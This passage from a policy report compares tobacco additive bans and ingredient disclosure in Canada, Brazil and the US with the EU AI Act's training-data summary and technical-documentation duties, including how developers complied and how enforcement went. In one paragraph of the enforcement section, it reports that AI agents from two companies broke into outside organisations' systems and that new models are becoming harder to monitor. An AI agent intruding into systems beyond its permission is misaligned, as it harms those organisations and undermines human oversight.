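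Estimates of quitting also depend on when researchers asked. *Tobacco use behaviors in response to menthol restriction*, a second review, reports that 29.1% of menthol smokers in one Canadian study had quit a month after the ban. The figures were 24% for daily menthol smokers and 20% for occasional ones after a year, and 12% and 10% after two years, presumably because many had relapsed. Another research team found that 21.5% of menthol smokers had quit after two years, compared with 14.0% of other smokers. This comparison is the most informative Canadian result because both groups faced the same taxes and warnings. It suggests that seven or eight in every hundred menthol smokers quit because of the ban.

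Canada's ban covers menthol and its chemical relatives at any level, whereas the European ban covers only a noticeable menthol flavour. In a Dutch survey after the European ban, 33% of people who had smoked menthol before it said they still did, compared with 20% in Canada. *Smoking prevalence and purchasing* suggests that banning the additive may therefore work better than banning the flavour, which is plausible for menthol use. But 26% of the Dutch smokers had quit, slightly more than in Canada, so Canada's stricter rule did not obviously produce more quitting. Self-reports are also unreliable, since the Canadian share still smoking menthol fell from 20% to 11% when researchers checked the brands people named.

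To keep their menthol customers, manufacturers replaced menthol brands with menthol-free versions in similar green packs, some labelled as suitable for menthol smokers. *Evaluating the Outcomes of the Menthol Cigarette Ban in England* reports mixed findings on substitution. Two Canadian studies found that most menthol smokers moved to ordinary cigarettes, and another found that adults commonly switched to products the ban did not cover, such as flavoured cigars.

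### Brazil's two lists

In March 2012 Brazil's health agency, Anvisa, adopted what was then the world's most comprehensive additive ban. The resolution, which Supreme Court justice Dias Toffoli (2024) reprinted in a vote, defines an additive as any substance other than tobacco or water that is used to make or package the product. It forbids ten categories of additives, including flavourings, sweeteners, spices, vitamins, stimulants such as caffeine, and all ammonia compounds. Like Canada, Anvisa used the food industry's lists to identify flavourings.

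One of the ten categories is "ameliorants", which the resolution defines as substances that reduce the irritating aspects of smoke. Anvisa thus banned additives that make smoke smoother, whether or not a smoker can taste them. This addresses the main concern about menthol more directly than a ban on noticeable flavours does.

Companies may still use the additives on a second list, such as glue, binders, burning agents, glycerol, propylene glycol and the colouring that makes a filter tip look like cork. They may ask Anvisa to approve others if they can justify the need and the additive does not change the taste or aroma. They may add sugar only to replace what the leaf lost in drying, and must declare the loss when they register the product. The sugar limit would be hard to enforce without this declaration, because a laboratory cannot readily distinguish added sugar from the leaf's own.

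The sugar rule seems to answer one of the industry's objections. Burley tobacco loses most of its sugar when farmers air-dry it, and companies argued that the ban would make it impossible to grow burley successfully. *Menthol and flavored tobacco products in LMICs*, a review covering low- and middle-income countries, lists this claim alongside warnings about lost jobs and illicit trade, and an argument that the ban was illegal. Industry front groups also organised demonstrations by tobacco farmers.

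Companies had 18 months to comply, and shops had another six to sell their stock. At the request of the National Confederation of Industry, Justice Rosa Weber of Brazil's highest court suspended the resolution's two lists and its deadlines on 13 September 2013 (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2023), days before the first deadline. The suspension lasted more than four years.

### Who may ban an additive

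The Supremo Tribunal Federal decided the case, *Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 4.874* (2018), on 1 February 2018. The justices voted nine to one for Anvisa's general power to make rules but split five to five on the additive ban itself, with Justice Roberto Barroso recused. The court needed six votes either to strike down the resolution or to uphold it with binding force. The challenge therefore failed and the court lifted the suspension, but lower courts remained free to decide the question.

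Weber, who had suspended the ban, now wrote the opinion in its favour. The 1999 law that created Anvisa lists cigarettes among the products the agency regulates because they endanger health. She reasoned that the power to regulate a product includes the power to decide, on technical grounds, what may go into it. Congress had already chosen the goal of reducing smoking, and cigarettes without additives would still be cigarettes. She argued that courts should accept an agency's reasonable and well-explained reading of a law that leaves the specific measures open. She cited the American *Chevron* doctrine, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

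Weber did set limits on Anvisa's power. Another clause of the 1999 law lets the agency prohibit products that break the law or pose an "imminent risk". She read this as a power for emergencies, such as pulling a defective batch of medicine, and not as a basis for banning products whose dangers come from normal use. She therefore justified the ban under the clause about regulating cigarettes.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes led the other five and repeated his view in a later case (Moraes, 2025). He argued that Congress had already decided how to restrict tobacco. Its anti-smoking law forbids sales to minors, mail-order sales, smoking in enclosed public places and nearly all advertising, but otherwise leaves adults free to buy cigarettes. An agency may fill in the details of a policy if Congress gives it standards to follow. Since Congress had said nothing about additives, Moraes concluded that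 Anvisa had made its own policy. He also thought that protecting children could not justify the ban, because selling them cigarettes was already illegal.

The industry's association, Abifumo, makes a similar argument in its brief. It accepts that nine justices upheld Anvisa's rule-making power, but argues that this power depends on intelligible principles from Congress, which it says are missing here.

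Moraes is right that the resolution left a great deal to officials. It defines almost everything except tobacco and water as an additive, then lists the additives it allows, and Congress debated neither the definition nor the list. His description of the ban as a total prohibition is less convincing, because unflavoured cigarettes remain legal. The argument about children is also weak. ACT Promoção da Saúde (2026) quotes a 2024 survey in which 18.5% of Brazilian students aged 13 to 17 had tried cigarettes, despite the ban on selling to them.

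Toffoli voted with Moraes in 2018. By November 2024 he was the lead judge in a new case, and he voted to uphold the resolution, though he still criticised it for using broad, open concepts instead of naming substances. If a majority adopts his proposed ruling, Anvisa will win partly on the basis of the "imminent risk" clause, which Weber's lead opinion in 2018 said could not support a general ban.

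Canada largely avoided this problem. Its Parliament banned additives by statute and expressly gave the cabinet power to amend the list of banned ones, so the 2017 menthol order did not depend on a general power to regulate.

### Forty lawsuits and a divided market

Tobacco Control Laws' *National Confederation of Industry (Confederação Nacional da Indústria) v. ANVISA* (2018) said later challenges were unlikely to end differently, but the headline of the Brazilian government bulletin Conicq's *STF veta aditivo nos cigarros, mas indústria pode recorrer em tribunais inferiores* (2018) warned that the industry could turn to lower courts. Companies did so, bringing more than forty lawsuits by August 2026, according to *Regulação de aditivos em produtos de tabaco* (2026) by ACT Promoção da Saúde, a campaign group that has filed arguments for Anvisa in the pending case. The two largest manufacturers,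 the Brazilian arms of British American Tobacco and Philip Morris, hold over 90% of the legal market and remain exempt from the additive ban under provisional court orders.

As a result, an additive can be illegal for one company and legal for its competitor. A decision by Anvisa (2026) describes an application to register a product with flavouring additives, which the agency refused in January 2025. While assessing the application, officials checked whether the company belonged to a tobacco industry association in the state of Bahia, presumably because a court order protected the association's members. The company was not listed as a member, and it later appealed.

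Brazil's registration system let researchers measure the effect of the delay. Companies must register each product and its contents, and the registry is public. Researchers counted 1,112 new registrations of tobacco products with banned additives between 2012 and 2023, and 641 for hookah tobacco, which is smoked through a water pipe. New registrations of both cigarettes and hookah tobacco peaked in 2020. Outsiders could not have established this in a country that kept such reports secret.

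ACT Promoção da Saúde also uses the registry to rebut the claim that companies cannot make cigarettes without these additives. In 2024 about a quarter of registered factory-made cigarettes contained none of them, and about 55% of all registered tobacco products complied. The cigarette figure shows that compliance is possible. But it counts registered products, not sales, and it doesn't show that any company reformulated a brand because of the resolution.

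The group's claims about smoking rates are less persuasive. Its May 2026 note links the delay to a 25% rise in smoking prevalence that reversed three decades of decline. Flavoured cigarettes were also legal throughout those decades, so their continued sale cannot by itself explain the reversal. A better reason for concern is that 56% of adolescent smokers in a 2025 survey used flavoured cigarettes, though this does not show how many would have smoked without them.

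In *The taste of smoke*, Oliveira da Silva, Bialous and colleagues (2019), several of whom worked at Anvisa, attributed the delay to lobbying, lawsuits and commissioned studies, all familiar industry tactics. They found no acceptable scientific basis for any of the industry's arguments. They may well be right about the science, but half the voting justices accepted the legal objection, which did not depend on it.

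The Supreme Court agreed in July 2023 to settle the issue for the whole country, in a case brought by a smaller manufacturer, Cia Sulamericana de Tabacos, that had lost in two lower courts. Voting began online in November 2024 and stopped several times when justices asked for more time. It resumed on 1 May 2026, and Justice Gilmar Mendes then moved the case to an in-person session of the full court. In August, fourteen years after Anvisa adopted the ban, the court had not set a date for that session.

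### The American flavour ban

Congress banned cigarettes with a characterising flavour such as strawberry, clove or vanilla in the same 2009 Act that created the section 904 reports. The ban exempted menthol. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 111–31* (2009) justified the Act partly as a way to protect young people. It estimated that halving tobacco use by minors would keep more than ten million children from becoming daily smokers and save more than three million from early death.

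The timetable shows that the US ban on flavoured cigarettes relied little on reported ingredient data. According to ISHN's *The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009*, a fact sheet from the time, flavoured cigarettes had to go by October 2009, but companies had until January 2010 to report their ingredients. Advertising already identified flavours such as cherry, so Congress did not need ingredient lists to know about them.

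The ban removed few cigarettes, because sweet-flavoured brands had only a tiny share of the market. R.J. Reynolds had already agreed with state attorneys general in 2006 to stop selling its candy and fruit flavours. Menthol cigarettes, which Congress exempted, accounted for more than a quarter of sales. Indonesia, the source of most clove cigarettes sold in America, complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2012 that banning cloves while allowing menthol discriminated against Indonesian products.

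Courtemanche and colleagues carried out the main study of the ban's effect on teenagers, which *The actual and anticipated effects of a menthol cigarette ban* summarises. They used the National Youth Tobacco Survey of American school pupils from 1999 to 2013. In the four years after the ban, the share of young people who had smoked a cigarette in the past 30 days was 17% lower than it would otherwise have been, but use of cigars, pipes and smokeless tobacco was 14% higher. The chance of using any tobacco product fell by 6%, so the move to other products offset much of the fall in cigarette smoking.

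These figures probably overstate what the ban achieved. It applied to the whole country at once, so the researchers had no unaffected American teenagers for comparison. Congress had also sharply raised the federal cigarette tax in April 2009, a few months before the ban, and left pipe tobacco and large cigars more lightly taxed. That change would produce the same pattern of fewer cigarettes and more cigars and pipes. Removing such a small group of brands also seems unlikely to have cut teenage smoking by a sixth. The shift towards cigars is easier to believe, because flavoured cigars remained available.

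Companies encouraged that shift. Kretek International, the main American distributor of clove cigarettes, introduced clove cigars that looked and reportedly tasted like the cigarettes they replaced, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. FDA warned companies that the ban covered any product that met the legal definition of a cigarette, however it was labeled. But FDA had no authority over products that met the definition of a cigar until May 2016, when it extended its rules to cigars and e-cigarettes, according to Counter Tobacco.

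### The menthol rule

Congress left the decision on menthol to FDA but required it to get a report from its scientific advisers, who concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from the market would benefit public health. In April 2022, FDA proposed banning menthol in cigarettes and flavours in cigars. It cited modelling that predicted 324,000 to 654,000 fewer deaths over 40 years. The agency sent the final rules to the White House in October 2023, where they stalled, and the new administration withdrew them in January 2025.

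Proposing the two rules together made sense. *The Public Health Impact of a Ban on Flavored Cigars* modelled how users would switch products. In its model, banning flavoured cigars alone would lead some smokers to switch to unflavoured cigars and cigarettes, while adding a menthol cigarette ban would move more of them to e-cigarettes or to no tobacco at all. These are only predictions, but they fit what happened after 2009, when flavours disappeared from one product and remained in another.

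Massachusetts adopted the first state ban on menthol cigarettes in 2019 (Tam, Jimenez-Mendoza and colleagues, *Responses to Real-World and Hypothetical Menthol Flavor Bans Among US Young Adults*, 2023). It did not need the lists of cigarette ingredients that it had failed to get.

### What a ban needs

A reporting rule can cover everything in a cigarette without anyone deciding which parts are harmful, but a ban must define its target, and each definition has drawbacks. Brazil's catch-all definition left few gaps but gave opponents their best argument in court. The American law targets flavours that people notice, which leaves room for dispute about when an additive is noticeable. For its menthol rule, the FDA proposed to consider the amount of flavouring, the taste, any cooling sensation and how the company described the product. The section 904 reports could have supplied the amounts, one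 of the few ways a ban would have directly used the ingredient data that companies reported.

Officials must also be able to check for whatever they ban. Finding one named substance is far easier than recovering a whole recipe. An inspector can buy a pack in Toronto and have it tested for menthol without the manufacturer's help. Added ammonia and sugar are harder to detect because tobacco naturally contains both, so a ban on adding them has to rely on company records, which inspectors need the power to check.

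The hardest part of banning additives is preventing substitutes. Companies can move a banned flavour to a heavier cigar, or replace a banned substance with another that has the same effect. After California banned the sale of menthol cigarettes in December 2022, manufacturers introduced "non-menthol" cigarettes containing a synthetic coolant that produces menthol's chill without its minty smell. Canada had anticipated part of this problem by also banning menthol's chemical relatives. Ingredient reports can alert FDA to new additives, but FDA would need a new rule to ban one across the market, and it spent more than a decade on a menthol rule without finishing it.

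## The European Union's public summary of AI training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training. The Act has no list of forbidden training data, unlike Brazil's tobacco rules, which list forbidden additives. Developers must use a form from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. The duty began on 2 August 2025, but the Office could not enforce it until a year later. For at least the first seven months, the largest developers published no summaries using the form.

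### What the summary is for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) combines a form with 34 paragraphs of instructions. The Commission issued it only nine days before the duty to publish a summary began. Developers must use the form even if they release their models free under open-source licences, although the Act excuses such developers from some other duties.

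According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests "to exercise and enforce their rights under Union law". Copyright holders are the only such group the preamble names. The Commission added people whose personal data a developer may have scraped, companies that want to know how varied the data are before building on a model, researchers, and customers who want to know whether a developer trains on their conversations. These readers need very different things. A summary is no use to a photographer looking for her own pictures, but it may be enough for a company in Tallinn that wants to know whether the data included Estonian.

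The summary must cover every stage of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning. It need not cover documents that a finished model retrieves while answering a question, unless the model is also trained on them.

### The form, part by part

In the first part, the developer identifies itself and the model, gives the date the model went on sale in the EU, and describes the data as a whole, including the types of content, the languages, the date of the newest material and the size. The developer reports size by ticking one of three boxes. The middle box for text covers 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (the short pieces into which software splits text), so a developer with 2 billion tokens ticks the same box as one with 9 trillion.

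The second part covers the sources of the data, and the detail required varies a great deal from one kind of source to another.

| Kind of data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets that anyone can download free | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media (text, images, audio, video) |
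| Other private datasets from third parties | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Web pages from the developer's own crawlers | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; dates; types of site and content; the top 10% of domain names |
| Data from users | Whether it used them, from which products, and in which media |
| Synthetic data | Names of the models that produced them, if on the market; information about any others |
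| Anything else, including human labelling and feedback | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data the developer used in the same medium. Developers can therefore use some notorious collections without naming them. Books3, the book collection in the copyright suit against Meta, has roughly 200,000 titles, or perhaps 25 billion tokens. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens of public text, Books3 would make up about 0.25% of it.

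Most fine-tuning data belong in the last two rows. If people rated the model's answers, the developer describes this in a paragraph of any length. If another AI model gave the feedback, the developer names that model. The form does not require the developer to disclose the raters' instructions, which would show much more about what the developer was trying to produce.

The third part covers how the developer processed the data. EU copyright law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, for instance with a machine-readable notice on a website. Developers must therefore explain which opt-out signals they honour. They must also describe in general terms how they keep out illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, but need not reveal internal business practices.

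The Commission expressly left out choices made to improve the model's abilities, such as which pages a developer's filters favour. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that a list of contents does little for accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset stay hidden. The form supports this argument on filtering, since two developers could start from the same web archive, each keep a very different 10% of it, and publish identical summaries.

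### Trade secrets and the list of domains

The Commission dealt with trade secrets by requiring different levels of detail for different data sources. Developers disclose the least about licensed data, because the rights holders signed the contracts and already know their data is being used. They disclose more about public datasets, which are not themselves secret. Developers don't have to publish the exact mix of data, so the public gets no equivalent of the gram weights that cigarette makers report to European governments.

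The EU's AI summary form is stronger in one respect than its tobacco rules, which let each company mark what it considers secret. The Commission weighed disclosure against trade secrecy once for all developers, when it wrote the form, so a developer cannot withhold a required answer by declaring it confidential.

The most contentious question concerns domains, the part of a web address that identifies the site, such as example.com. The developer ranks the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each and lists the top tenth. A developer that crawled ten million domains would list a million, which is why the Commission suggests a downloadable file. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex, in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty about the requirement's scope soon after the form appeared.

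Large sites hold much of the text on the web, so the top tenth of domains would probably account for most of what a developer took. A newspaper publisher could learn a lot from such a list. A novelist's small website would probably not be on it, and if the developer took her novel from a big site full of pirated copies, the list would include that site but not mention the novel. The Commission recommends that developers answer individual enquiries about domains that are not on the list, but developers may refuse.

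The list also has a large gap. Many developers use Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of web pages. The archive counts as a public dataset, so a developer that relies on it gives the archive's name and a link but lists no domains. This is enough if the developer also identifies the edition, because anyone can then look up which sites it contains.

Open Future, a European policy group, had proposed its own version of the form. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it credits the Commission with adopting its categories of source and its demand that the form cover every stage of training, but criticizes the official version for replacing exact figures for the size and composition of the training data with broad ranges.

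Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) argues that the leading developers all pre-train on nearly the same public material, so honest domain lists would look almost identical and reveal nothing of competitive value. This is plausible for web data, and publishing the 599 tobacco additives likewise seems to have done the companies little harm. But Open Future had no complete lists to compare, and its argument does not extend to fine-tuning data, where developers probably differ more. The argument also does not remove the fear of copyright suits.

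### The first year, without enforcement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models followed before mid-December. Open Future reprinted everything the models' documentation said about training data, which was one short passage from each company. OpenAI mentioned public information from the internet, information from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. Google listed the form's kinds of source almost one by one without details, so the passage's writer had probably read the form. All three companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers.

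In January 2026, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin and at Mozilla looked for summaries to grade. They first searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none, according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that month that they were working on understanding the requirements, while Mistral did not reply.

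The researchers did find four summaries from smaller organisations, and an unlabelled document from Microsoft that resembled the form. To grade them, they divided the form into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives a contact. The largest groups were 54 checks on general information and 46 on crawled data. Each check earned 1, 0.5 or 0, weighted by importance. Some counted towards a transparency score, which measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct. The others counted towards a usefulness score, which measured whether people could find and understand the document. The researchers then averaged the scores and turned them into letter grades.

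Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss AI Initiative, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Hugging Face's SmolLM3 got B+ for both. Bielik, a Polish model, got B+ for transparency and C+ for usefulness, partly because its developers referred readers to outside papers for details of their public datasets. The image company Bria got B+ and A with a short document because it trained only on licensed data, and the form requires little information about licensed data.

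Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model scored 33% and 25%, a D and an F. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", and it left out the part about user data. The researchers were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as its legal summary.

These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form. One researcher scored each summary and a second checked the result, which is weaker than having both score it independently. More importantly, neither could see the training data, so a complete and consistent summary would have scored well even if it was false, much as a false ingredient list could earn a certificate from the CDC.

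Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), concluded that rich companies could manage what small teams had managed. They are right that big developers could do the work, but those developers face copyright suits, whereas a small team that trains mostly on public datasets has little to fear from naming them. The same month, an AI Office official said that some smaller developers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information, including through the summary (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026).

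The European Parliament called for more openness about copyrighted training material in a resolution on 10 March. The European Commission replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), promising that the AI Office would check summaries against the form once it had the power to do so. The Commission also left open the possibility of revising the form and said it would explore other ways for rights holders to get the information they need.

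### Thirty-nine summaries, then eighty

The large developers published their summaries around the time enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) reports grades for 38 summaries, typically C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness.

The most serious omission was the domain list. The form requires developers to say which websites they crawled, but the lab found none that had. Anthropic's summary had no information about the domains it scraped, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025, alleging that it scraped users' comments to train its Claude models. Most developers acknowledged using Common Crawl but did not identify the edition, so readers could not use it to reconstruct the list. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, which website owners need to know to block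 them.

Other answers were too vague to use. Anthropic wrote that "some data was collected up to" a given date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for that model. xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child sexual abuse material. Google covered whole families of models in one document, even where the models differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, which revealed differences between them.

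The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. The Commission's instructions call for summaries to be clearly visible on the developer's website and published wherever the model is distributed. OpenAI had also published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for its sibling GPT-5.6 Sol. This might be lawful if one model is a version of the other, but OpenAI intends to treat such models as separate in future.

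By early December *GPAI Training Transparency*, the website where the AI Accountability Lab posts its grades, listed 80 summaries as found and 46 as missing. Part of the rise comes from summaries of older models. Twelve of the 16 summaries still awaiting a grade are Microsoft's, and some of those cover 2023 models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

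The Chinese companies' summaries are a better sign of progress. In August the lab found only one, from MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu, whose recent models the lab had mentioned in August, are not listed as having a summary or as missing one. If those companies offer general-purpose models in the EU, the count of 46 is probably too low.

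Google is missing the most summaries, 14, including those for its Veo 3.1 video model and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic is missing six and OpenAI four. GPT-5.6 Sol was still on the list of missing summaries.

The quality of the summaries has barely changed. Of the 64 the lab had graded, 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness. All six of OpenAI's summaries, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, have the same grades, C+ and D+. All eight of Anthropic's have a D+ for usefulness. The best grades still go to small or public-spirited developers such as the French start-up Pleias, which got A+ for both transparency and usefulness.

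A low grade does not prove that a developer broke the law, because the researchers counted the form's optional fields as if they were compulsory, to reward developers who volunteer more. The domain list is required, however, and any developer that runs its own crawlers would find it hard to justify leaving it out.

### What the AI Office can do

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists these powers and calls informal talks with developers the "first tool of choice". A missing or inadequate summary can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's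 *General FAQ*. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, and for the largest technology companies it would be billions of euros.

The Office raised copyright at the same time as safety and security, although Borak (2026) had reported in July, in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, that it would probably begin with priorities such as those two. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the Office. That date fits a Euractiv interview from 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described using the new powers for the first time that week.

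Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about security, outside testing and the monitoring of use. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. It chose developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered earlier informal enquiries. A company that ignores a formal request gets a second one, and can then be fined for not replying. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

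The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic reported in October may belong to the earlier round, rather than mark the start of enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews story of 14 October about questions to both companies after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems, but the three topics Virkkunen listed were the same as in August. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a further set of questions to the two companies in late November, about those incidents and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. None of these later questions concerned summaries, and there is no sign that the Commission has fined anyone over a summary.

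The August requests may still have had an effect. The number of summaries the lab could find doubled in the four months after enforcement began, and several Chinese companies published for the first time. Some of the increase may have come from the lab getting better at finding summaries, or from the new models that companies released in those months. But the contrast with the first year is large. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all failed to meet a legal duty while nobody could punish them, and all three had published at least some summaries by the week the enforcement powers took effect.

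The Office had 140 staff in the months before August, 40 of them working on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Its total staff was about an eighth the size of the workforce at the FDA's tobacco centre. A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030.

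Staff numbers do not explain the blank fields, though. A small group of academics found and graded 64 summaries, largely by reading them, and an official could find out in an afternoon that a company had left out its domain list. Checking whether a completed list is true takes far more work, because someone would have to compare it with the developer's crawl records, and the Commission's notice rules out checking for individual works. In the open letter that Uuk describes, Pour Demain and other groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare, though their examples are computing power and safety tests.

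Outsiders may expose a false summary before officials do. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower channel. In tobacco, internal documents that reached a journalist revealed why ammonia was used, which a decade of official lists had not shown.

### Whether the data have changed

No developer appears to have said that it dropped, replaced or licensed any training data because of the summary, and outsiders have no good way to find out. The leading companies published almost nothing about their data before the duty began, so there is no earlier account to compare with their first summaries. Those summaries omit the domains and Common Crawl editions needed to compare them with later ones. If a developer removed a pirated library before its first summary, the summaries would not show the change, just as tobacco filings would not show that a company had dropped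 an additive before its first filing.

The documents have changed a little. The Swiss team behind Apertus met the researchers, acknowledged the problems they had found, and promised to take them into account. The next version, Apertus 1.5, kept its A+ for usefulness but fell from A to B+ for transparency.

Developers who keep training a model on new data must update its summary at least every six months. Anthropic and Mistral already publish separate summaries for related models. If the summaries named the domains and datasets used, a reader could compare them and see when a source disappeared.

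The form also gives developers a reason to change their data in ways that do not help rights holders. They must name a large public dataset, but need only give a general description of a little-known private collection from a data broker. A developer could avoid embarrassment by replacing the public dataset with the private collection, even if both contained the same books. Some tobacco companies reportedly changed their Canadian brands for a similar reason. There is no evidence that an AI developer has made such a switch, but its public summary would not show it.

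## The European Union's confidential file and the reporting of fine-tuning

The public summary covers what a developer trained its model on. A second document, which the AI Act calls technical documentation, covers how the developer trained it and is not public. Under Article 53(1)(a), developers of general-purpose models must write this file, keep it up to date, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Article 53(1)(b) also requires them to give a shorter set of information to companies that build products on the model. Both duties began in August 2025, as did the duty to publish the summary.

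Officials also receive European tobacco filings in full, while the public sees only part of them. But tobacco companies must file every recipe before the product goes on sale, and an AI developer has to provide its documentation only when an official asks for it.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the file. A developer must describe its training methods, its key design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". It must also record where the data came from, how it selected and filtered them, how many data points there were, and how much computing and energy the training used. These requirements apply "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so developers of small models can write less.

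The word "fine-tuning" appears only in the annex's second part, which applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing. Developers of these models must describe in detail their "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". For all other models, fine-tuning counts as part of the training process, and developers can write as much or as little about it as they like.

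Companies that build on a model get less information. The list for them on the European Commission's *Annex 12* page includes the type and origin of the data and how the developer curated them, but not the training methods. A firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can therefore learn how the developer cleaned the web text, but not what kind of answer the developer rewarded during fine-tuning.

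Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights, need not write either document unless the model has systemic risk. The reasoning is that open release already makes a model transparent. Anyone can inspect an open model's architecture, but the weights do not show how the developer fine-tuned them. The public summary is still compulsory, so a small open-source developer must publish a paragraph about its human feedback but need not document its training methods for anyone.

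### The form, field by field

In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose transparency chapter commits signatories to documenting their models. The chapter includes a form that the Commission presents as an easy way to meet the legal duty to do so. By late 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it, while Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. Companies that do not sign must still document their models, but in their own format.

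The *Model Documentation Form* marks each field for the AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model, or some combination. These are the fields that bear on training:

| Field | What the developer records | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Main stages, methods, key choices, what the model is designed to optimise for (about 400 words) | AI Office and national authorities |
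| Decision rationale | How and why it made the key choices (about 200 words) | AI Office and national authorities |
| How data were obtained and selected | Methods of collection, annotation and synthetic generation; rights to third-party data (about 300 words) | AI Office and national authorities |
| Number of data points | Two significant figures for the AI Office, one for national authorities | AI Office and national authorities |
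| Computing used | Two significant figures for the AI Office, the order of magnitude for national authorities | AI Office and national authorities |
| Data curation | Cleaning, filtering and similar steps (about 300 words) | Both authorities and companies that build on the model |
| Data provenance | Tick-boxes for the kinds of source | Both authorities and companies that build on the model; the public summary has more detail |
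| Model dependencies | Names of any models it modified | Both authorities and companies that build on the model |

The form protects trade secrets partly by giving some recipients less precise figures. For example, the AI Office gets the number of weights in the model to at least two significant figures, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get only a range. The Office could use the form's figures on data to check the public summary, which gives only very wide ranges.

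However, the EU form suggests only 400 words for the whole of training, whereas Canada requires cigarette companies to diagram the manufacturing steps for each brand. The form's sample answer describes fine-tuning in one sentence, as further training on "a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" (passes through the data) to align the model with human values. A developer could copy that sentence almost unchanged and be accurate.

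The form also does not separate the amount of fine-tuning data from the rest. A developer that used 15 trillion tokens in total would report 1.5 × 10¹³, and the next figure it could report is a trillion tokens higher. A fine-tuning set of 10 billion tokens, enough to change a model's manner completely, would be lost in the rounding.

### Secrecy and its cost

Article 78 requires the Commission, the national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. They may request only what they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Act keeps the exceptions in EU trade-secret law, including the one for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Under the form's instructions, the AI Office must also state the legal basis and purpose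 of each request, and national authorities must make their requests through the Office.

These rules answer most of the trade-secret objection. When researchers asked Google in 2025 how much computing it had used for its Gemini model, Google declined to say, arguing that such numbers, combined with a model's architecture and a summary of its data, could help competitors or attackers work out its approach. This is a much stronger reason not to publish the numbers than to withhold them from an office bound to secrecy, although an official could still leak the documents or a hacker could steal them.

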